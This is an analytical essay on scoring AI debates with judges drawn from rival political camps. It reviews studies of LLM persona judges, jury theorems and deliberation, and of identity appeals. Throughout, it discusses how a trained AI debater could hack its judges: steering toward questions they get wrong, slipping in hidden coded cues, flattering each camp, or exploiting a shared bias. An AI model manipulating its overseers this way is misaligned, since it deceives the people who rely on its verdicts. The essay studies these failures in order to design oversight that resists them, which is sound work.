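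Independents raise the opposite difficulty, because they may be numerous without being a group. Their views are also not always midway between the parties' views. In the December 2021 Birdwatch survey, independents rated the algorithm's chosen notes much as Republicans did, and far less favourably than Democrats did. Treating independents as a camp gives a veto to people who may share nothing except a dislike of parties. But if they are left out, the scoring ignores the judges who are probably least swayed by party insults. The Northern Ireland Assembly takes a middle course by counting members who are neither nationalist nor unionist only towards the overall majority. Debate organisers could copy this by requiring a majority of all judges as well as a majority of each party's camp, although independents might fairly complain that their votes count for less.

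### Who draws the lines

On X, engineers make these decisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that even the fivefold heavier penalty on intercepts is an arbitrary setting, and that a different value would change how many notes appear to have support from both sides. A company that set up political debates this way would decide which disagreements count, mostly through numbers that few people would ever examine.

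Konya and colleagues offer a better model. A group with members from every side reviewed the draft questions for each dialogue and revised them until everyone found them acceptable. A similar group could approve the list of camps, the minimum size and the rule for independents. It should decide before anyone knows which debater will defend which answer, since afterwards each side would favor whichever grouping helped it.

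### Can AI personas replace a camp?

Training a debater may take thousands of verdicts, far more than human panels could cheaply provide. One shortcut is to build each camp from personas by telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 60-year-old conservative farmer, but current models tend to produce caricatures.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. The resulting AI judges were more accurate than the humans (78.5 percent versus 70.1 percent) but agreed with them only 66 percent of the time. Two judges with those accuracy rates would agree on about 61 percent of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. These personas did not improve agreement, which was 68 percent for the same model without them. An AI judge that stands in for a political camp has to make the same mistakes as that camp,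 even though higher accuracy is better for finding the truth.

Newer models still exaggerate partisanship. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared LLM personas with real respondents to three American surveys. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models, and its personas varied less than half as much within a party as real people did. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made the answers too consistent, but the two smaller models answered each question separately and also exaggerated partisanship.

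The personas also overreacted to messages, which matters more for debate. Bang and colleagues showed them news-style passages on topics such as crime and health care, taken from an earlier experiment with people. The passages had moved human opinion by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but they moved the personas by 0.64 with one model and 0.45 with another. A debater trained on such judges would learn to treat framing as several times more persuasive than it is with people.

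Small changes to a persona can make a large difference. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from an American election survey and let them follow one another on a simulated social network. With full political profiles, the two parties separated almost completely. The researchers then removed a few partisan statements, such as whom the persona loved or hated and how it had voted, but kept its ideology and main political concerns. Ties between the parties came close to the levels in real Twitter networks. Adding hobbies and other non-political details instead did not reduce the polarisation. The researchers suspect that a model treats each survey answer as a standing instruction, whereas a person may hardly care about most of the questions.

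Bang and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by giving each persona a level of political interest, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its own party. With the two smaller models, these personas matched the pattern of human opinion better than other personas that were about as consistent as people. One model's answers became closer to random when it was told only that people hold mixed views. With GPT-6.1-Sol the improvement was partial, and even the improved personas reacted to messages three to five times as strongly as people did. All the surveys were American, so the method is untested in countries with many parties.

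Personas may do better where party discipline is strong. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a simulation of votes in the European Parliament that scored 0.793 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. But politicians usually vote with their party group, so a model that overstates party loyalty loses little accuracy there. The same paper cites a study in which AI models debating one another drifted towards left-leaning positions even when researchers had given them opposing identities. AI camps might therefore be too partisan when each judge answers alone and not partisan enough after a discussion, in which case no single correction would fix both problems.

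Organisers who still want to use camps of AI judges should first show the same debates to human judges from each camp, with identity appeals in some speeches and not in others. Each AI camp needs to match the human camp's average verdict and the number of votes that an insult gains or loses. If an insult loses more votes among the AI judges in the insulted camp than among the human ones, a cross-camp rule will seem to discourage identity appeals more than it would with people.

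## Should judges vote separately or deliberate together?

Judges should probably record their verdicts before the camps talk to one another. In the main experiment on this question, discussion made human judges more confident but no more accurate, and it led AI judges to give way to the majority whether or not the majority was right. Voting separately also has a weakness, because if most judges share a mistake, a majority vote makes that mistake more likely to win.

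### How a majority can be better or worse than its members

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why several judges can be more accurate than one when they choose between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that all the judges have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and the majority of a very large panel is almost certain to be right (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

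If each judge's chance is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. When each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p = 0.3, the sum is 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, or 21.6 percent.

| One judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
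|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |

Judges who belong in the top row on ordinary questions may belong in the bottom row in a debate. UK AISI points out that trained debaters could steer the argument towards unusual questions that people tend to get wrong, so a low error rate on everyday questions is weak evidence that judges will be accurate in a debate.

Juries are one proposed defence against judge hacking. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) suggests "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. A debater who exploits one juror's blind spot then gains little if the other jurors don't share it, but Voudouris warns that combining their votes can amplify the error if they do. A related paper cited by Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), argues on theoretical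 grounds that juries could help. Its open questions include how diverse jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether AI jurors should join them.

### Secret votes can still share a mistake

Keeping judges apart stops them from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy room among the causes that can lead several people to the same mistake. In a debate, all the judges read the same speeches. The rhetorical tricks that Liu and colleagues tested shifted verdicts even though each participant judged alone.

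Suppose each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right in four out of five debates, but misleading speeches cut this to 30 percent in the rest. A single judge is then right 62 percent of the time, and a majority of seven judges is right 72 percent of the time. No panel can do better than 80 percent, because adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely in the debates with misleading speeches.

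Mixing camps helps if the speeches that mislead one camp do not mislead the other. If each Green judge is right about a claim 30 percent of the time and each Rural judge 80 percent, the majority of a hundred Greens would almost certainly be wrong, while the majority of fifty Greens and fifty Rurals would be right about 85 percent of the time. If the Rurals were also right only 30 percent of the time, the mixed panel would do no better than the Greens alone.

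The mixed panel does better because one camp can outvote the other. A cross-camp rule with a no-verdict option prevents this, so the misled Greens would usually block the right answer and the debate would end without a winner. Mixed camps help in a different way under this rule, since a wrong answer can win only if it misleads both camps.

Panels of AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how closely errors matched within panels built from a single model, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Qwen3 panels scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and MiniMax panels between 0.66 and 0.71. At 0.95, seven judges give hardly more information than one. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model panels was right 89.61 percent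 of the time, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single model.

Organisers can prevent some shared errors. Carro and colleagues found that one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83 percent of the time when the correct side's argument came first and only 42 percent when it came second. If every judge reads the speeches in the same order, this bias affects the whole panel. Showing each order to half the judges in each camp would largely cancel it out.

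### People who voted and people who talked

In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, 507 people judged claims on ten topics, including nuclear fusion and quantum computers. The researchers first sorted them by prior belief, asking them to choose between two general statements, such as that humans had or had not developed supersonic aircraft. In the debate conditions, participants then answered a narrower question on the topic, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Some then discussed the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

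| Procedure | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains in the first three rows were statistically significant. Among single judges, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent in the false-belief group and from 61.7 to 70.2 percent in the true-belief group. In a comparison condition, people questioned one AI adviser that argued for a single answer. Their accuracy did not improve, but their confidence rose more than that of people who read a debate.

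The researchers formed the 72 voting trios afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each trio would have voted. The trios' accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, while their members' own accuracy rose by only 13. The jury theorem predicts a larger gain for trios when a debate moves judges' accuracy from just below 50 percent to just above it. If independent judges improved from 45 to 58 percent, a majority of three would improve from about 43 to 62 percent. Part of the trios' larger gain therefore comes from starting lower than single judges, and their advantage after the debate is only about 4 or 5 points.

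Weighting votes by confidence beat a simple majority by two trios out of 72, which could easily be chance. It might still help, because confident answers were right more often among people who judged alone after reading a debate. Of the answers they gave with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all their answers.

Neither kind of vote fully overcame a false belief held by most of the group. When at least two members of a trio started with the false general belief, the trio was right 41.7 percent of the time after the debate with simple voting and 44.4 percent with weighted voting. Both figures were up from 19.4 percent but still below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

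In the human discussion groups, two to four people exchanged messages for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. During the discussion, 4.7 percent switched to the right answer and 5.5 percent switched away from it, yet average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Because discussion can raise confidence without improving accuracy, a vote weighted by confidence should use confidence ratings collected before judges talk.

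Earlier research was more favorable to discussion. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked for one minute made better judgments than their members had made separately. Discussion may help less after a debate, when judges have already read arguments for both sides.

### AI judges gave way to the majority

Carro and colleagues also told each AI judge to hold either a true or a false general belief and put the judges in panels of three or seven. In every panel, one belief had one more judge than the other. In most panels, all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

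With three copies, simple voting was right 53.8 percent of the time after the debate and weighted voting 55.3 percent, neither significantly better than before the debate. Panels that had to reach a consensus did worst. The majority was right in 49.0 percent of these panels before deliberation, but only 44.0 percent ended with the right answer. Most of the decline was in panels where the true belief had started with a majority. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6 to 81.9 percent.

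Some of this fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it never agreed. About 4 percent of the panels, or roughly 16, never agreed. In total, 24 panels went from a correct majority to an outcome scored as incorrect, so up to two thirds of those may have failed to agree. Under a no-verdict option, they would have counted as undecided.

Deliberation did, however, clearly put pressure on judges to conform. In panels of three without a consensus requirement, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Minority judges gave in even when they were right. In panels of seven copies, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those with the false belief adopted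 one 8.6 percent of the time.

Panels did better when they were diverse, combining several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and giving the judges different demographic descriptions. Deliberation raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but slightly lowered that of seven identical judges, from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. In the diverse panels, minority judges who held the false belief switched to the right answer 27.8 percent of the time, while those who held the true belief gave it up only 11.1 percent of the time. The gain for diverse panels of three was smaller and not statistically significant.

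The study does not show whether the different models or descriptions were responsible, because it changed both at once. The researchers also never tested voting in diverse panels, so a vote might have done as well as the discussion. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results under any procedure.

Carro and colleagues call their results on panels preliminary. No outside experts checked the statements, and the questions required specialist knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning. The AI judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so some of their apparent stubbornness may have been obedience to the first instruction. Most importantly for judge hacking, the debaters had fixed statements to defend and nobody had trained them to exploit the panel. A trained debater could look for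 claims on which most jurors are wrong.

### Partisan crowds can learn from each other

Carro and colleagues summarise *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) as finding that political bias did not destroy the wisdom of crowds, and that social influence made people more accurate and less polarised.

How judges exchange their views may matter. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity* describes an experiment in which people judged whether online content was true and then exchanged judgments with peers. Each group saw two true and two false items. Before the exchange, Republicans trusted the content more than Democrats did. Exchanging judgments as probabilities improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between the parties.

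This is encouraging because someone can report being 60 percent sure without defending a position to the group. Debate judges could likewise give an estimate, see a summary of the other judges' estimates, and then answer again. But neither experiment had trained debaters competing to persuade the participants. And if social influence brings the camps' answers closer together, it is harder to tell whether a debater persuaded both camps or one camp persuaded the other.

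### Collect verdicts before the camps meet

A cross-camp rule depends on how each camp judged the debate, and discussion between camps can change those judgments. The speech that insulted the Rurals in the carbon tax debate won over 90 percent of the Greens and 10 percent of the Rurals. Suppose every Rural opponent then joined a discussion group in which most members were Greens who supported the tax. If a quarter of those opponents gave way, as minority AI judges did when they were free to disagree, Rural support would rise to about 33 percent. If they gave way at the rate seen when judges had to reach consensus, it would rise to 58 percent, giving the speech a majority in both camps.

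People may conform less than this, since only about 10 percent of the human judges changed their answer during discussion, in either direction. But discussion did not improve their accuracy, so letting it affect the score would add a risk for no clear benefit. Discussion within a camp carries the same risk, because a confident majority could silence members who disagree.

Organisers could ask each judge for a private verdict and a confidence rating as soon as the debate ends, and calculate the debaters' scores from those alone. If they weight votes by confidence, they should do so separately within each camp, so that a camp whose members tend to report higher confidence doesn't gain influence over the result.

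Judges could discuss the debate after voting separately, which may make people more willing to accept the outcome. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, a study of who should moderate online content, found that allowing discussion made juries of ordinary people seem more legitimate to Republicans, and the pattern was much the same across the political spectrum. Organisers could record a second verdict after the discussion and publish it next to the first without changing the debaters' scores.

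None of these panels scored debaters by camp. In Carro and colleagues' trios, two people with one belief could outvote a third with the other. Their results for single judges allow a rough estimate of what a cross-camp rule would have done. Suppose seven judges from the true-belief group and seven from the false-belief group read each debate. Suppose also that judges in the first group are right 70.2 percent of the time, those in the second are right 44.4 percent of the time, and all their errors are independent.

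| Rule | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all fourteen judges | 62% | 20% | 19% |
| Majority in each camp | 33% | 8% | 59% |

The cross-camp rule produces far fewer wrong verdicts, but mainly because it produces fewer verdicts overall. Its verdicts are right 81 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the pooled vote. These figures would change if judges in the same camp tended to make the same errors.

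Larger panels may not solve this. If the average judge in one camp remains wrong after the debate, adding judges from that camp makes a correct verdict less likely. A larger panel does give a more precise estimate of how much of the camp each debater persuaded, which a cross-camp rule needs whether or not the camp is right.

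## Does the rule make appeals to political identity stop paying?

A cross-camp rule probably makes open insults a losing tactic, but there is little evidence that it discourages quieter appeals to identity. In theory, an identity appeal wins votes in one camp and loses them in the other, so a debater who needs both camps should drop it. This holds only if judges respond to partisan signals and the offended camp reacts strongly enough. It also requires that debaters have something better to say, learn to say it, and cannot hide the appeal from the people it would offend.

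Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) reason similarly in *Rescuing Counterspeech* about replies to false claims on social media. A reply that pleases only people inclined to believe the claim probably doesn't correct anything, and a reply that pleases only people who already disbelieve it, such as one that mocks the believers, changes nobody's mind.

The scoring rule determines how much support a debater must lose in the offended camp before an appeal to political identity stops helping. Suppose the panel is the one from the carbon tax debate, with sixty Greens and forty Rurals, and an appeal raises a debater's support among the Greens by g points and lowers it among the Rurals by l points.

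| Rule | When the appeal helps the debater |
|---|---|
| Pooled | l is less than 1.5 × g |
| Max-min with a forced vote | l is less than g |
| Max-min with separate ratings of each debater | Rural approval after the appeal is still higher than Green approval was before it |
| Majority required in each camp | Green support rises above half and Rural support stays above half |

Compared with the evidence-based speech, the more effective insult in that debate gained 40 points among the Greens and lost 35 among the Rurals, which is why it helped the debater even under max-min with a forced vote. The effect of an appeal therefore depends on how much support it gains in one camp relative to how much it loses in the other, and hardly anyone has measured this directly.

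### Partisan raters

Party strongly predicts how people rate one another's fact-checks. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied volunteers in the Birdwatch pilot, and MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives the share of notes that each party's volunteers rated helpful:

| Raters | Notes written by Democrats | Notes written by Republicans |
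|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

The volunteers were also more likely to fact-check tweets by members of the other party than tweets by members of their own. Democrats were three times as likely to do so, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely.

These gaps are large, but partisan signals in the notes may not have caused them. Volunteers mostly corrected the other party's tweets, so raters may have disliked seeing an ally corrected. The notes may also have differed in quality. Without a figure for notes by writers of unknown party, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from favouring one's own side and how much from hostility to the other. The volunteers' work still had some value despite their partisan motives. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that volunteers had flagged, and in 86 percent of cases at least one fact-checker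 agreed that the tweet was misleading.

Birdwatch dropped its majority rule on 28 February 2022 and told raters in a banner that a note now needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. They mapped who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably and measured how neatly this network split into two opposing groups. On a scale where 0 is what randomly shuffled ratings would give and 1 is a perfect split, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Raters became less inclined to divide into two blocs even though they became more critical, with the share of unfavourable relationships rising from 32 to 39 percent.

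The pattern also held among people who rated in both periods, so newcomers do not explain it. But the study had no comparison group, and other things were changing on the platform at the time. Even if the new rule caused the whole change, most of the division remained, with a score of 0.65, so judges in a cross-camp debate would probably still respond to party.

### What an appeal gains and what it costs

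Some of the closest evidence on gains and losses comes from experiments with moral frames, the values a message appeals to, such as fairness or loyalty. *Green and Good* (2025) tested five frames for climate messages on 715 American adults. It found that matching the frame to a reader's own values did not make the message seem more effective, but a mismatch made it seem less effective. If identity appeals worked the same way, they would lose more support in the opposing camp than they gained in their own, and would fail even in a forced vote.

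That would favor the rule, but a finding about moral values may not hold for party insults. Also, the participants were rating how effective a message seemed, and people can find a message clumsy and still be persuaded by it. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes a different drawback. Liberals were less willing to share a message on social media if it used conservative terms to promote a cause they supported. Sharing is public, though, and a judge who votes in private has less reason to worry about sounding like the other side.

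*The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of party labels themselves, but on writers. The researchers asked 432 Democrats and Republicans to each write a note about a misleading political post, then paired them to agree on a joint version over chat. Only some pairs learned each other's party. Experts and 1,610 other partisans rated the notes from 0 to 10. The table shows how much better the joint notes were than the notes people wrote alone.

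| Raters | Partner's party hidden | Partner's party shown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.76 | +0.16 |
| Democrats | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Republicans | +0.54 | −0.04 |

Knowing a partner's party removed most or all of the benefit of working together, and raters from both camps noticed the loss. This happened even when the partners belonged to the same party, so hostility between the parties cannot be the whole explanation. The chats were not significantly more partisan either. Pairs who knew each other's party lengthened their notes less, but this explained only part of the effect.

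The experiment does not show how readers react to a partisan speech, but it suggests an easy precaution, not telling debaters which camp each judge belongs to. In a political debate, however, debaters will often be able to infer the camps from the question alone.

### What could a debater say instead?

Punishing identity appeals is more useful if some other kind of speech wins votes in both camps. Moral reframing, or arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds, once looked promising. Feinberg and Willer reported in 2013 that American conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection when a message presented it as keeping nature pure. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) reported similar success with appeals to conservative values such as patriotism.

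Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) only partly reproduced Feinberg and Willer's findings among 699 Turkish speakers. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the work of Wolsko and colleagues in two studies, with the analysis fixed in advance. Conservative framing did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together in their attitudes or in what they said they would do. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, argue that reframing climate messages works as long as the writer makes no false assumptions about each side's values.

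Reframing may work better outside climate policy. In two American experiments with 4,138 participants in total, a presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform won more support by appealing to patriotism, family and tradition than by appealing to equality and social justice. The extra support came from conservatives and moderates. So a debater may be able to persuade the other camp by appealing to its values, but this may not work on the carbon tax, the subject closest to the failed replications.

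Plain information has a better record. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in one-to-one text conversations. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and its advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups examined. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different kinds of human persuader.

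The AI was told to persuade by supplying information, and the researchers attribute its advantage to how much it could supply. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. This suggests that debaters can use information instead of identity appeals to persuade even opponents. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* is consistent with this, since its messages had similar effects across parties, although they had more effect on people already worried about the climate.

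A debater facing a mixed panel would find this harder, because the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could answer each person's objections and faced no opposing debater. Even its 48 percent would fall just short of a majority in a camp whose members all started out opposed. A debater who persuades by making many claims may also make false ones.

### Does the reward change what people write?

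Ovadya and Thorburn expect people to write differently once a platform stops rewarding divisive posts with attention. Two years after they made this argument, *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) still listed the effect on content producers as an open question. The largest field experiment with bridging-based feeds did not answer it either.

That experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Participants saw either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers estimate that this undoes about two and a half years of the long-term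 rise in American polarisation.

The alternative feed closest to a cross-camp rule replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to value. Its estimated effect was to reduce polarisation, but this was not statistically significant, and people spent less time on X. A feed that promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts had no significant effect on polarisation, but one that also demoted insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage did. The difference between those two feeds was not statistically significant, though the result still adds a little to the case for penalising insults directly.

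These results don't show how writers would respond to the altered feeds, because so few people used them that politicians and journalists had no reason to change their posts. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted such a feed, because creators would then adapt, but their design could not test this.

Birdwatch did change the reward for everyone at once. To see whether the notes improved, Bertani and colleagues drew 80 notes at random from each period, whether or not the platform had approved them, and asked ten people to judge each one. The judges found the later notes more helpful on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). They rated only helpfulness, so the comparison cannot show whether writers had toned down their partisan language.

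AI writers may adapt to the rule more readily than people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated AI-written notes on X more positively than human-written ones. So an AI can win approval from one camp without losing the other's, at least when it is correcting a post and nobody replies. But the study compared AI and human writers, so it does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

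### Phrases that only one camp notices

A cue doesn't hurt a debater's score in a camp that fails to notice it. In the 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power", a phrase from a hymn that many evangelical Christians would recognise and many other listeners would not. The coded racial language that worried Irving and Askell works the same way, though its message is far uglier.

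Suppose 55 percent of the Greens and 45 percent of the Rurals support the debater arguing for the carbon tax. The debater then adds a phrase that only the Rurals recognise as their own, which raises their support to 55 percent and doesn't change the Greens'. If every judge must pick a side, the debater goes from a tie to a 10-point win under max-min. If a win requires more than half of each camp, the debater now wins, whereas before neither side did.

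A phrase that only the Greens recognised, and that raised their support to 65 percent, would also be worth 10 points in the forced vote. It would not break the stalemate, because the Rurals would still be at 45 percent. Requiring a majority in each camp therefore gives debaters less reason to signal to their own supporters, but makes a hidden signal to the reluctant camp more valuable.

In a debate, unlike in Community Notes, an opponent can defend against the cue by pointing it out. If the opponent tells the Greens that a phrase comes from a Rural campaign song, some of them may hold it against the debater. But this also alerts Rurals who had missed the reference. An opponent can make the same accusation about an innocent phrase, and judges who don't know the slang will struggle to tell which accusations are fair.

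Organisers could test for hidden cues by showing some judges a speech with the suspect phrase and others the same speech without it. If the phrase made the speech more persuasive to one camp and had no effect on the other, that would suggest a hidden cue but not prove it, because a good argument that matters to only one camp would produce the same result. For example, promising a rebate for long drives might win over Rurals and leave Greens indifferent. Someone would still have to read the phrase and decide whether it gives a reason.

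### A separate appeal for each camp

A political campaign can send one message to farmers and another to cyclists without either group seeing the other's. In a debate, all the judges read the same transcript, so a Green judge sees whatever the debater says to please the Rurals. This makes tailoring appeals to each camp riskier, but it can still work.

Suppose a speech contains one appeal to each camp, and each appeal gains 12 points in its target camp and loses 5 in the other. The debater gains a net 7 points in both camps, which helps under all the rules described above. If each appeal instead gained 5 points and lost 12, the debater would lose a net 7 points in both. *Green and Good* suggests that the second case is more likely, because it found that a mismatched frame did harm and a matched one brought no benefit. However, its readers saw messages with one frame each, and nobody seems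 to have tested a speech that mixes frames.

The risk of appealing to both camps also depends heavily on what the debater says. If it tells the Greens that the tax will finally make drivers pay and tells the Rurals that drivers will hardly notice it, the opponent can quote the two sentences side by side. Compliments are safer. A debater could say that Greens were right to raise the alarm about the climate and that Rural families have looked after the land for generations. These compliments give no reason to adopt the tax, but they don't contradict each other, and few judges would be offended by praise for their neighbours.

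Some tailoring is legitimate. The expected fall in emissions may matter more to Greens and the rebate more to Rurals, and a good speech should cover both. The rule cannot distinguish this from flattery because it counts only votes. Scoring arguments one at a time would catch those that one side detests, but it would miss a compliment attached to an argument that both sides accept.

Long speeches leave more room for separate appeals to each camp, and AI systems write at length. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and the elite debaters averaged 54. A strict word limit would force a debater to choose between flattering the Greens, flattering the Rurals and making its case. But it would also cut some of the best material, the information that seems to make AI systems persuasive.

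### Open partisanship and quieter signals

Citations are a good test of quieter political signals, because a link to a partisan website hints at the writer's politics without insulting anyone. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) analysed 41,128 notes on X and more than 2.8 million ratings of them. Notes that linked to highly biased sites were about 7 percent less likely to be rated helpful than notes that linked to sites with little bias. The penalty was larger on political posts. Left-leaning sources also lowered perceived helpfulness more than right-leaning ones, by an average of 3.8 percent compared with 1.5 percent.

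Including a link mattered much more. It multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.7, though careful writers may be both more likely to add links and better at writing notes. A one-standard-deviation rise in positive wording increased the odds by less than 2 percent. Links to professional fact-checkers were associated with more helpful ratings, while links to scientific papers were associated with fewer.

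Solovev and Pröllochs measured the share of all raters who found a note helpful, so their result does not show whether a biased source lost votes in both camps or gained some in one and lost more in the other. *Request a Note* (2025) comes closer to the cross-camp question. It found that notes citing politically neutral sites were rated more helpful and received less polarised ratings. Both studies are observational, and biased sites may also do worse because their reporting is less reliable.

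Even if the 7 percent penalty is accurate, it is a weak deterrent. In a forced vote, a slanted source that pleased a debater's own camp would need to gain only a few votes to be worth citing. Openly partisan language is riskier because the insulted camp is almost certain to notice it and the opponent can quote it. A debater that dropped its insults but kept its slanted sources, half-hidden slogans and compliments for each camp could still do well under a cross-camp rule. An organiser who counted only the insults would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

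## Can a debater win both camps through a common enemy or a shared mistake?

Yes. A cross-camp rule can catch an error only if the camps differ over it. Suppose 70 percent of Greens and 70 percent of Rurals wrongly believe that the revenue from a carbon tax would go abroad, and they vote against the tax while everyone else votes for it. The debater arguing against the tax wins 70 percent of each camp, so it scores 70 percent under the pooled, equal-weight and max-min rules. It passes any threshold below 70 percent, and a no-verdict option does not help because the camps agree.

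A shared-bias appeal is an argument that wins over every camp by using a prejudice, enemy or mistake they share. A cross-camp rule may even encourage such appeals, since a debater who no longer gains by insulting the Rurals can still gain by insulting a group not represented on the panel.

The rule gives some protection once the debater defending the tax starts to correct the mistake. On a panel of 60 Greens and 40 Rurals, 42 Greens and 28 Rurals would hold the false belief about the revenue. If the defender corrects that belief for 15 Greens but only 4 Rurals, its rival keeps 27 Greens (45 percent) and 24 Rurals (60 percent). The rival still wins a pooled vote by 51 to 49, but if a win requires more than half of each camp, the debate ends without a winner. Correcting a shared mistake in one camp can therefore prevent a wrong verdict, but the defender must correct it in both camps to win.

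### An enemy outside the room

A debater could tell both camps that foreign oil companies are behind the campaign against the carbon tax. Even if that were true, it would not show that the tax cuts emissions.

The usual psychological explanation for why such appeals might work is the common in-group identity model. Dovidio and Gaertner explain in *Reducing Prejudice* that when members of two groups start to see themselves as one larger group, they extend the favouritism they already showed their own side to their former rivals. Their evidence comes from laboratory and field experiments and from surveys of a multi-ethnic high school, merging banks and blended families. The model doesn't require an enemy, and much of the evidence concerns cooperation rather than speeches. But under this model people are still biased towards their own group, which now includes more people, so a debater who makes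 both camps feel included in the word "we" may gain goodwill from both without offering any evidence.

In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) compared shared identities with shared enemies among 32,059 American partisans. A text about the national identity that Democrats and Republicans share reduced hostility between the parties by 9.2 points on a 100-point scale. Another text, which said that readers belonged to an "exhausted majority" and that the news media stirred up division to gain an audience, reduced it by 10.2 points. A video presenting the superrich as the common enemy of most Democrats and Republicans had one of the smallest effects, less than 2 points. Shared identity seems to reduce hostility more than a shared enemy does, though the treatments differed in many other ways. Although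 it reduced hostility, the exhausted majority text also increased support for undemocratic practices.

Research on foreign threats is closer to what a debater might try. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) tested the old idea that Americans come together against a foreign adversary. In a June 2019 survey experiment with 2,500 adults, most participants read a short report about the dangers from China, based on a real US intelligence assessment, and a control group read nothing. Some versions of the report were credited to nonpartisan experts and others to the Trump administration.

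When the report came from experts, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in how threatening they found China was about a third as large as in the control group. When the same report came from the Trump administration, the gap was twice the control group's, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not. Neither source brought the parties' views on using military force closer together, and attributing the report to Trump roughly doubled that gap. No version significantly reduced the parties' dislike of each other. Myrick also studied speeches in Congress and presidential approval ratings. Members of Congress once spoke about the adversary in less partisan terms during crises, but in recent crises they often have not. Crises had a small, brief effect on the partisan gap in approval.

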